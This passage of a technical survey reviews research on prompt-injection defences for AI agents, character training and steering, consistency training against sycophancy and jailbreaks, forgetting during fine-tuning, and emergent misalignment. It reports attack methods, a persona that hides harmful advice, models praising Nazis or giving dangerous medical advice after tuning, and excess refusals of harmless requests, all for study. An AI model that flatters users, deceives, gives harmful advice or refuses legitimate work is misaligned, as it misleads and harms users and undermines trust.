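The planning model can write a program to pay a named bill without seeing the bill, because the agent only has to read the file and then send the money. But if the user says "do what my landlord's letter asks", the right program depends on whether the letter requests a higher standing order, a signed form or a phone call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases, where untrusted data specifies the steps, as a fundamental limitation of the approach. The agent could complete the task if it took its steps from the letter, but an attacker could then influence those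 steps too.

The planning model can prepare for some possibilities by writing a branch for each. Foerster and colleagues found that programs for operating a desktop computer need many more branches. An average CaMeL program for AgentDojo had 52 lines, five tool calls and four branches. Their programs for desktop tasks had 213 lines, 41 calls and 40 branches, and about half of each program never ran. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because the planning prompt included ready-made routines. Someone who controls part of the screen can still supply false information that affects which prepared branch runs.

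Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance on AgentDojo differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested CaMeL's released code through an adapter and found much lower performance. No attack succeeded in 629 cases, but the CaMeL agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks without attack (29.9%) and 31.0% of cases under attack. SecureClaw completed 59 of the same 97 tasks without attack.

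Unpredictable steps can explain only part of that gap. Li and colleagues count only six AgentDojo tasks that require the agent to change its plan after seeing data, so at least 24 of the 30 tasks that separate the two systems must have failed for other reasons. The planning model has to write code in a restricted version of Python for data whose format it hasn't seen, and any mistake can end the task. The adapter may also have caused failures. CaMeL's performance loss on predictable tasks probably depends heavily on how well the planning model writes programs, and a stronger model should reduce that part of the loss.

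### All three methods on tasks that need replanning

Fixed plans have an advantage on predictable tasks, and Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to remove it. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software repositories and daily life, and 560 security cases. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and includes at least one helpful instruction in third-party text. The researchers ran all the defences in the same set-up in 2026, so the defences' results can be compared directly.

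| Model and defence on AgentDyn | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o, request repeated | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, delimiters | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o, CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 10.0% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

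The prompt defences did little or nothing to reduce GPT-4o's utility, but they also prevented few attacks. The ten-point gain from repetition amounts to six tasks and may be chance, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed two fewer tasks with the same defence. Protection also varied by model. Delimiters cut attack success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11.9% to 3.8%, while repetition raised it slightly on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

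Meta-SecAlign's fall of only three points in attack success understates its improvement over unmodified Llama, which completed just 10% of its user's tasks. An agent that fails at most of its user's tasks will often fail at the attacker's as well. Debenedetti and colleagues likewise found in AgentDojo that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Meta-SecAlign completed more than five times as many user tasks as unmodified Llama, yet carried out fewer of the attacker's. Its attack success was still well above the 1.9% that Chen and colleagues measured on AgentDojo.

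CaMeL's scores on AgentDyn are zero because every task there needs replanning, which CaMeL cannot do. Such tasks make up about 6% of AgentDojo, and their share of real work is presumably somewhere in between. If a share $r$ of a developer's tasks needs replanning and CaMeL completes a share $s$ of the rest, its overall utility is $(1-r)s$. With $r$ at 30%, a purchasing agent could finish at most 70% of its tasks, however good the planning model became.

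Filters, which are wrappers that scan tool results for injections, had severe false positives. A detector from the security company ProtectAI reduced GPT-4o's utility from 53.3% to zero because it could not tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. Meta's PromptGuard2 did not reduce utility without attacks, but under attack the agent's utility was 20.8%. When PromptGuard2 detects an injection, it discards the whole tool result, including the facts the agent needs.

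Wrappers need not reduce utility this much. *CT0* (2026) tested three guards that inspect tool results and proposed actions, on 32 AgentDojo tasks and 64 attacks. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 tasks and 16 attacks succeeded. With the first guard, it completed 13 tasks and four attacks succeeded. With the second, it completed 22 tasks and two attacks succeeded. The third, which matched fixed text patterns, stopped every attack, but the agent completed the user's task in only 18 of the 64 attacked cases, compared with 42 without a guard. All three guards were in the same place around the agent, so the differences in utility came from how well each one classified the results and actions it inspected.

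Some newer architectures are less strict than CaMeL so that agents can complete more tasks. DRIFT also makes a plan in advance, but a validator can approve changes to it. On AgentDojo, DRIFT left GPT-4o's utility about the same and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 78.3% to 73.4%. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o with DRIFT completed 30.0% of tasks without attack and 27.1% under attack, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded. GPT-4o completed no tasks with CaMeL and 53.3% with no defense.

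Whether such a wrapper is worthwhile also depends on how vulnerable the model is without it. AgentSys, which isolates the processing of tool results, raised GPT-4o's AgentDojo utility from 70.9% to 76.7% but lowered GPT-5.1's from 84.8% to 74.9%. GPT-5.1's drop amounts to ten of 97 tasks and could still be due to chance. Without a defence, GPT-5.1 carried out only 3.8% of the attacks, so the wrapper had much less to prevent. However, Li and colleagues suspect that recent models have trained on the widely used attack text in these benchmarks. If so, 3.8% understates the risk from unfamiliar attacks. Defences often weaken against attackers who adapt to them, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge of their own. CaMeL limits which calls can occur however an injection is worded, which is the main reason a developer might accept completing fewer tasks.

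## Giving an assistant a character by prompt, activation steering or training

A character is supposed to show in every reply, unlike a spending limit, which matters only when the agent is about to pay for something. The simplest way to avoid side effects is to leave most inputs alone, as the three-step scaffold for surrogate goals does. This doesn't work for a sarcastic assistant, which has to be sarcastic even when it answers a geometry question. It is also harder to tell side effects from the target behaviour. For example, if an assistant with a relaxed character gives less detailed proofs, that could count as either.

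*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared a system prompt, activation steering and fine-tuning as ways to give three small open models a character. The models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, had already been trained as assistants. The 11 characters include one that is sarcastic, one that is poetic and one that apologizes too much. Three others concern values: "loving", "flourishing" (which tells hard truths and puts humanity's good first) and "misaligned" (which hides harmful advice behind a helpful manner).

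### From a written character to changed weights

The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each character. The humorous character's constitution includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The first training stage uses DPO, the preference training described earlier. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution $c$ in its system prompt and answers a user's message $x$ in character. The model in training answers the same message without the constitution. The first answer becomes the preferred one and the second the rejected one:

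$$y_w \sim \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x), \qquad y_l \sim \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x).$$

The student then learns to favour $y_w$ when given only $x$, which turns a prompted behaviour into a trained one. If the teacher's responses exaggerate the character, the student learns to exaggerate it too.

In the second stage, the model writes its own training text. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 conversations with itself, playing the same character on both sides. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts is meant to teach the model details of the character that the constitution left out. For example, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Both stages train LoRA adapters, which the researchers merge at the end.

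Activation steering needs no such training. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word fragment, called a hidden state. To find a direction for sarcasm, a developer can record the hidden states for sarcastic and plain answers and subtract one average from the other, which gives a vector $v$. When the model is in use, code adds this vector at a chosen layer. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a benchmark of such methods, write this as

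$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the original hidden state and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Setting $\alpha$ to zero restores the unmodified model. At any other strength, the basic method adds the same vector on every input, relevant or not.

### Asking the assistant to drop the act

Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly each method fixed a character by adding instructions to abandon the character to 500 ordinary prompts. One instruction was to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to the model's "real identity". A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from, so a high score means the character was still recognisable.

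System prompts were the least robust method, and models given them often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering did much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning had the best average score across the models, and using both of its stages worked better than using only the first.

A prompted model that drops its character when asked is following the user's instruction, but a trained model that stays sarcastic may be following it too, because sarcasm has become its default. The test therefore shows a change in the model's default, which is what the researchers wanted to find out. But a user with bad news to discuss may want to turn the jokes off, and would find the least robust method the most convenient for doing so.

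In a second test, the original model wrote a plain first answer, and the trained model wrote the next one after the user said "Tell me more". A plain first answer tends to make the next one plain too. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
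| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage clearly helped, but it also trained the model on 12,000 more texts in character, so the gain could come from the extra training rather than from self-reflection. The published scores do not include prompted or steered models, so they cannot be used to compare training with prompting or steering.

### How coherent the characters were

Steered models sometimes exaggerated their characters. When asked whether vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, a Llama model steered to be sarcastic produced a long run of hyphenated words in capital letters, while the version trained to be sarcastic made a readable joke about YouTube comments.

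GLM 4.5 Air judged which of two answers was more coherent. The table shows how often it chose the fully trained model's answer.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| First training stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The comparison with prompting on Gemma has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it is close to a tie. Maiya and colleagues had the impression that Gemma exaggerated its prompted characters less than the other two models. If that explains the near tie, training may add little coherence for any model that can already play a character well. They tested no model above 10 billion parameters.

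The set-up also favoured training in several ways. GLM 4.5 Air was both judge and teacher, so it may have rated answers like its own more highly. The trained models had learned from examples of a larger model playing the character, while the prompted models had only the constitution to work from. The researchers kept only the judgments that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers. This removes position bias but also many near-ties, so 89.2% is the win rate among pairs with a clear winner.

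### Checking the claim of no capability loss

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training does not degrade capability, except with the misaligned character. They tested only the three characters that concern values, on five benchmarks: TruthfulQA, MMLU, Winogrande (working out what an ambiguous word refers to), HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a text) and ARC Challenge (school science questions).

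| Model and character | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Flourishing | 42.9 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Misaligned | 34.1 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
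| Loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |

Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell with both benign characters, which contradicts the claim. The flourishing version lost 6.8 points, which is odd because that character is supposed to tell hard truths. Each score has a standard error of 1.2 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.7, and the drop is four times that.

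Qwen's Winogrande score rose by 10.7 points with the same character, a change just as unlikely to be due to chance. The misaligned version gained 7.7 points, so good character can't be the cause. Something common to all the training runs probably changed how the model assigns probabilities to the answers. Averaging the five scores for the flourishing character would show a 1.5-point improvement for Qwen and hide the loss on TruthfulQA.

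On Llama, the flourishing character's 3.3-point loss on MMLU is within the published standard errors of 3.3 and 3.4 points, but those errors look too large. A test of about 200 questions would give a standard error of 3.3 points, while MMLU has about 14,000 questions, which would give about 0.4. The published figure may be an average of the errors for the separate subjects. If the researchers ran the full test, the loss is real. All ten of Llama's scores with the two benign characters also fell, by between 0.5 and 3.3 points, which suggests a small general loss of capability on that model. Gemma's results were mixed, with HellaSwag up by more than five points and MMLU down by about one.

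The misaligned character's lower benchmark scores may be partly intended, since its constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice. The benchmarks can't show whether the model has lost the ability to answer correctly or has learned to choose wrong answers.

The scoring also misses much of what a character does. A program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers, and the model writes nothing, so an assistant would lose no marks for rambling or apologizing too much. The researchers didn't test mathematics, code or tool use. They also didn't run the prompted and steered versions on these benchmarks, so the paper doesn't show which of the three methods reduces capability least.

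### What activation steering costs

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured that loss of capability for steering and prompting together. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that finds relevant internal features from a description such as "be funny" and sets their strength automatically. Two Llama models answered 171 MMLU questions, with written reasoning, in each of 14 styles. GPT-4o-mini scored the style and coherence of the answers out of 5.

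| Method | 8B: style | 8B: coherence | 8B: accuracy | 70B: style | 70B: coherence | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the style more than the prompt did, but it lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points compared with no steering. Answers without the required answer tag counted as wrong, so some of the loss is due to garbled output rather than bad reasoning. Steering the smaller model to be "educational" reduced its accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options.

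Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting gives the best overall balance. That is fair for the smaller model, but on the larger one the prompt raised the style score by only 0.02, and a method that hardly changes the target behaviour is unlikely to do much harm to general capability. Some styles, such as "professional", already scored near the maximum without steering, which left less room for improvement. The study also doesn't show whether a weaker setting of Auto Steer could match the prompt's effect on style without harming capability.

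Steering doesn't always cause losses this large. Ding and colleagues compared four ways of finding the steering vector on older models. On Llama 2 7B, using the difference of averages changed scores on four general benchmarks by no more than one percentage point. A method based on principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most, lowered the same model's scores by 20 points on reading comprehension and 14 on MMLU. On a hallucination test, it also reduced the share of answers matching the target from 58% to 28%, while the difference of averages raised it to 84%.

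Activation steering was less dependable in a comparison on refusal across four models. It passed the benchmark's test for preserving capability on every model but failed the test for control on all of them. On Llama 2 7B, for example, it raised the target answer's probability from 0.65 to 0.77, short of the required rise of 0.15. Its results on that model also varied too much across questions, with a variance of 0.05 against a limit of 0.02. The comparison had no prompting baseline.

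*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain instruction with up to six forms of internal steering on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, using tasks closer to an agent's work. For simple format rules, such as using no commas, the instruction worked 90 to 96% of the time and the best steering method 28 to 39%. No steering method got a model to end its answer with "Hope this helps!". Steering can apparently push a model towards a general manner far more easily than towards an exact sentence, which may explain why it did better with the characters in *Open Character Training*.

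Tool use gave a similar result. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing details or decline, and then make the right call once they had what they needed. With an instruction, Qwen3-8B succeeded at both steps in 24.5% of cases, compared with 18.3% for the best steering method and 13.0% with neither. In longer conversations with tools, steering did slightly better than the instruction, at 10.5% against 9.5%, but the difference was only six conversations in 600.

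When Cai and colleagues told the models to reason more briefly, the models shortened their reasoning by 30 to 42% but lost three to five points of accuracy on mathematics problems. Steering Llama with a vector taken from a trained classifier shortened its reasoning by only 23% and lowered accuracy by 17 points.

### Whether a persona in the prompt lowers accuracy

Many system prompts begin by giving the model a role, such as that of an experienced cardiologist. An early study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), found that most roles made no significant difference to factual accuracy in six models. More recent work finds that roles can improve some parts of an answer and worsen others.

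Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report that expert personas lowered MMLU accuracy from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. However, a long "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on a set of jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%. They suggest that personas strengthen what models learn in later training, such as tone, format and refusal, but interfere with recall of facts from earlier training.

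Lost recall can't be the whole explanation. With expert personas, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on MMLU's social science questions, but a model that had only forgotten the facts should still get about a quarter right by guessing. The persona probably also disrupted the form of its answers.

A role can make larger and newer models worse at following format instructions too. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real requests in which users had assigned the model a role and wrote a version of each without it. Both versions had the same checkable constraints, such as a word count or output in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. The role lowered strict compliance in all eight models, by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 30 for Llama 3.3 70B. If an agent's harness expects JSON, it may be unable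 to use even an expert answer that is in the wrong format.

The benefits were less consistent. Expert-depth scores rose by 18 to 20 points for four Qwen3.5 models and by 7.7 points for GPT-5.4. Sonnet's barely changed, and its factual-correctness score fell by 4.6 points. Ji and colleagues also warn that roles lead models to add unsupported details, such as invented references. Their figures only weakly support this, since the relevant score never fell by more than 2.5 points and rose slightly for GPT-5.4.

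Describing the user in the prompt can also affect accuracy. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that descriptions unrelated to the question typically lowered accuracy, in the worst case by 55% of its original level on biomedical questions. Descriptions that matched the question's subject often helped. An assistant that puts stored facts about its user into every prompt could therefore lose accuracy even if no one asks it to play a role.

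But prompts often fail when the aim is to lower accuracy, as it might be for a tutoring company that wants a simulated pupil who makes mistakes. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) told Qwen 2.5 14B to act as a student who struggles with mathematics. It still got 91% of school problems right, compared with 92.5% when told to act as a strong student. Llama and Olmo models followed the instruction much better.

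Their remedy runs the model with the persona prompt and with a default prompt, then exaggerates the difference. If $z^{s}$ and $z^{d}$ are the scores that the two runs give to each possible next word fragment, the model samples from

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(z^{s} + \alpha\,(z^{s} - z^{d})\big),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. With $\alpha = 1$, the weak student's accuracy fell to 31.5% and the strong student's only to 90%. With $\alpha = 2$, the figures were 11% and 75.5%, so the stronger setting also damaged a character that was supposed to be good at mathematics. Dong and colleagues also used the method to keep specialist assistants on their subject and describe acceptance of legitimate questions as stable. Their own results show it falling on Llama from 98.9% to 72.5% with $\alpha = 1$ and 43.9% with $\alpha = 2$.

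Hu and colleagues tried to keep a persona's benefits without its losses by training the benefits into a LoRA adapter that runs only when needed. A small classifier, the gate, switches the adapter on or off based on the model's early representation of each question. When the adapter is off, the unmodified model answers, as in the three-step scaffold. Here the refusal rate is an average over three sets of harmful requests.

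| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B: MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B: refusals | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.7% | 60.3% | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| Expert prompt | 69.0% | 67.3% | 46.3% | 62.0% |
| Adapter always on | 67.4% | 59.6% | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Adapter with gate | 71.7% | 63.7% | 68.4% | 52.9% |

On Qwen, the gate sent only about 6% of MMLU questions to the adapter. Keeping the adapter always on lowered the MMLU score by 4.3 points. If the gated questions suffered the same loss, the overall score would fall by about 0.3 points, but the measured loss was zero. The gated model also kept almost half of the prompt's gain in refusals. On Llama it kept none of that gain, and opening the gate more often would not have helped, because the adapter didn't raise refusals there even when it was always on.

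## Training for consistent answers, and why some training causes forgetting

Consistency training aims to change a model's replies much less than character training, which changes nearly all of them. It teaches the model to keep giving its usual answers when something irrelevant in the prompt would otherwise sway it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, partly as a remedy for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

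For example, a model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switch to A if the user adds "I like answer A". The question alone is the clean prompt, and the version with the misleading cue is the wrapped prompt. The model's answer to the clean prompt is the training target, so nobody has to write one.

### Matching answers or matching hidden states

In the output-based version, called BCT, the model first answers every clean prompt. Supervised fine-tuning then makes one pass through the data and raises the probability of each answer $y$ given the wrapped prompt:

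$$\max_\theta\ \log P_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}), \qquad y \sim P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights. Variant A of the surrogate-goal training had the same form, with a default threat as the clean prompt.

The activation-based version, ACT, compares hidden states instead of answers. If $h_{\theta,t,l}(x)$ is the hidden state at position $t$ and layer $l$, training minimises the average of

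$$\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}}) \big\|^2$$

over all layers and over the stretch of text with which both prompts end. The model writes no answers during this training.

Before trying ACT, the researchers checked that matching hidden states could help. While Gemma 2 2B processed a wrapped prompt, they overwrote its hidden states with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they overwrote the states at only a single middle layer, the figure was 65%.

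They then trained five models and tested them on MMLU. In each cell below, the first figure is how often the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on unaltered questions. The last column shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | GPT-3.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
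| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

BCT and ACT both clearly reduced sycophancy in the four Gemma models. On Gemini, BCT helped a little and ACT's gain was within the margin of error. Gemini's MMLU score fell by 1.2 points with BCT, which is probably more than chance, and by 2.5 with ACT, although Irpan and colleagues describe BCT as not harming MMLU scores. ACT also scored below BCT on MMLU in three of the five models, despite their statement that it tended to have smaller side effects there.

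### Answers borrowed from another model

A fixed set of training answers can be what Irpan and colleagues call stale data. The answers may follow guidelines that the developer has since dropped, or they may come from a weaker model, in which case the stronger model learns to answer less well. The GPT-3.5 answers test this argument. When Gemini was trained on them, its accuracy fell by 24 points and it became more sycophantic.

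The damage varied by model. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 4B lost almost no accuracy, while Gemma 2 2B lost eight points, even though a model that small was unlikely to be stronger than GPT-3.5. The quality of the borrowed answers therefore can't fully explain the losses. A mismatch in style may also matter, but Irpan and colleagues leave that question open.

The second experiment, on jailbreaks, gave weaker support for training on a model's own answers. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. BCT trained the model to respond to them with its own refusals of the undisguised requests. In one test, this cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the share of harmless, jailbreak-like requests that Gemini answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. When it was trained on refusals from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model only one generation older,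 it still answered 87.5%.

Gemini scored 85.4% on MMLU after training on its own refusals and 84.9% after training on the borrowed ones, both about five points below the untrained model's score in the sycophancy experiment. Training a model on its own answers can evidently do harm if they all demonstrate the same behaviour. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with helpful answers would reduce the excess refusals, but they left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

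### Measuring how far training has moved a model

The usual explanation for the advantage of a model's own answers is that they change its behaviour less. A common measure of that change is the KL divergence. For a prompt $x$, an original model $\pi_0$ and a tuned model $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}.$$

It is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows quickly when the tuned model makes the original's usual answers rare.

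Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the original model gives them 90% and 10% of the time. If training changes the split to 80/20, the divergence is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.04 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If training reverses the split to 10/90, the divergence is 1.76 nats. The probabilities have moved eight times as far, but the divergence is almost 50 times as large.

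Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that this number predicts forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. Some models learned by supervised fine-tuning on answers from an outside source, and others by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a program marks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, whereas those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost more of their old abilities the better they did on the new task.

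The researchers measured KL divergence only on prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, across training methods. In a small image classifier, which took little enough compute to train many times, it accounted for 96%, while the size of the weight changes accounted for only 34 to 58%.

Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier for a more direct test. It had to answer with any even digit when shown an even handwritten digit, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so many different patterns of answers would be perfect. The researchers calculated which perfect pattern was closest to the original network's answers and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers mattered more than the algorithm.

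An example shows why training a model on its own samples keeps the change small. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and correct answer C 10% of the time. If training keeps only the correct answers the model writes, it moves towards 75% B and 25% C. If an outside author always demonstrates C, it moves towards 100% C. The reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, where $\pi_0$ is the original distribution and $\pi$ is the one training moves towards, is $\ln(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$ in the first case and $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.30$ in the second.

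Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own samples in this way gives the smallest reverse divergence of any distribution that is always correct. Their forgetting results use forward divergence, so the proof doesn't quite apply to them. But reverse divergence predicted forgetting in the classifier nearly as well, at 93%.

### Where the explanation holds and where it fails

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed the advantage of reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training Llama 3.1 8B on a larger model's answers to MMLU questions raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

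They also found that forgetting depends on when the model writes its own answers. Forgetting was still severe when the starting model wrote them all before training, but there was little or none when the model wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data. As the weights change, saved answers become less like what the current model would write. Consistency training also saves its answers in advance, so it may not be fully protected from forgetting, though a single pass leaves less time for this mismatch to grow.

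The link between KL divergence and forgetting is less well established than the advantage of fresh samples. Chen, Razin and colleagues report that it did not always hold in their experiments, and tests from 2026 gave mixed results. In *GFT* (2026), supervised fine-tuning of a small mathematics model produced both the largest divergence and the most forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found more forgetting with larger divergence on one dataset, but often less on another, and each of its correlations uses only six results. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that forgetting increased with divergence under evolution strategies, a training method based on random changes to the weights. It found no link under reinforcement learning, where performance on old tasks stayed stable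 and there was little forgetting to predict.

There is also a mathematical reason for caution. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a limit on how much an old task can suffer. For a task scored between 0 and 1, it amounts to

$$|\text{change in old-task score}| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}$ is the average divergence over whole answers to prompts from the *old* task. If that is 0.02 nats, the score can change by at most 10 percentage points. Divergence on new-task prompts gives no such guarantee, for the same reason that DPO's frozen copy limits side effects only partly.

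Shenfeld and colleagues chose prompts from the new task because nobody can list everything a large model could already do. Their measure is an easy-to-compute warning during training, but a developer who cares about particular abilities should measure those too. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reuses samples of earlier data in training. Penalising divergence on those samples prevented forgetting better than ordinary training on them did, although a model's limited capacity still made some forgetting unavoidable.

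### Harmful conduct learned from insecure code

KL divergence and capability scores don't measure whether a change in behaviour is harmful. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For instance, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

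The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

In two control experiments, models did not become misaligned on these tests. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code but with user requests that gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Since the code was identical in the second control, the flaws alone can't have caused the misalignment. Betley's team suggested that insecure code implies malice when it is given without warning, but not when a teacher has asked for it.

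At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, but not with correct advice in the same fields (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They also found a direction in GPT-4o's hidden states that corresponds to a toxic character. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in tuned models.

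Reinforcement learning also caused the effect when the researchers rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers. Training a model on its own samples may preserve its old skills, but it doesn't prevent bad behaviour if the reward favours it.

Restricting training to very few parameters doesn't help either. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. It adds that such a model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a test of refusals alone could miss the problem.

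How often the effect appears depends on the model and the training data. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o trained on insecure code, but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters. When trained on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. The study's test questions about harm and safety overlap with medical advice, so part of that result is the trained behaviour showing up in the test.

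### Remedies, and misconduct that ordinary tests miss

The easiest remedy is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models trained on insecure code usually learned the task before they became misaligned. On average, the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment had learned 93% of the task. GPT-4o's developer does not provide such checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Early stopping failed for medical advice, where misalignment always appeared before a model had learned 90% of the task.

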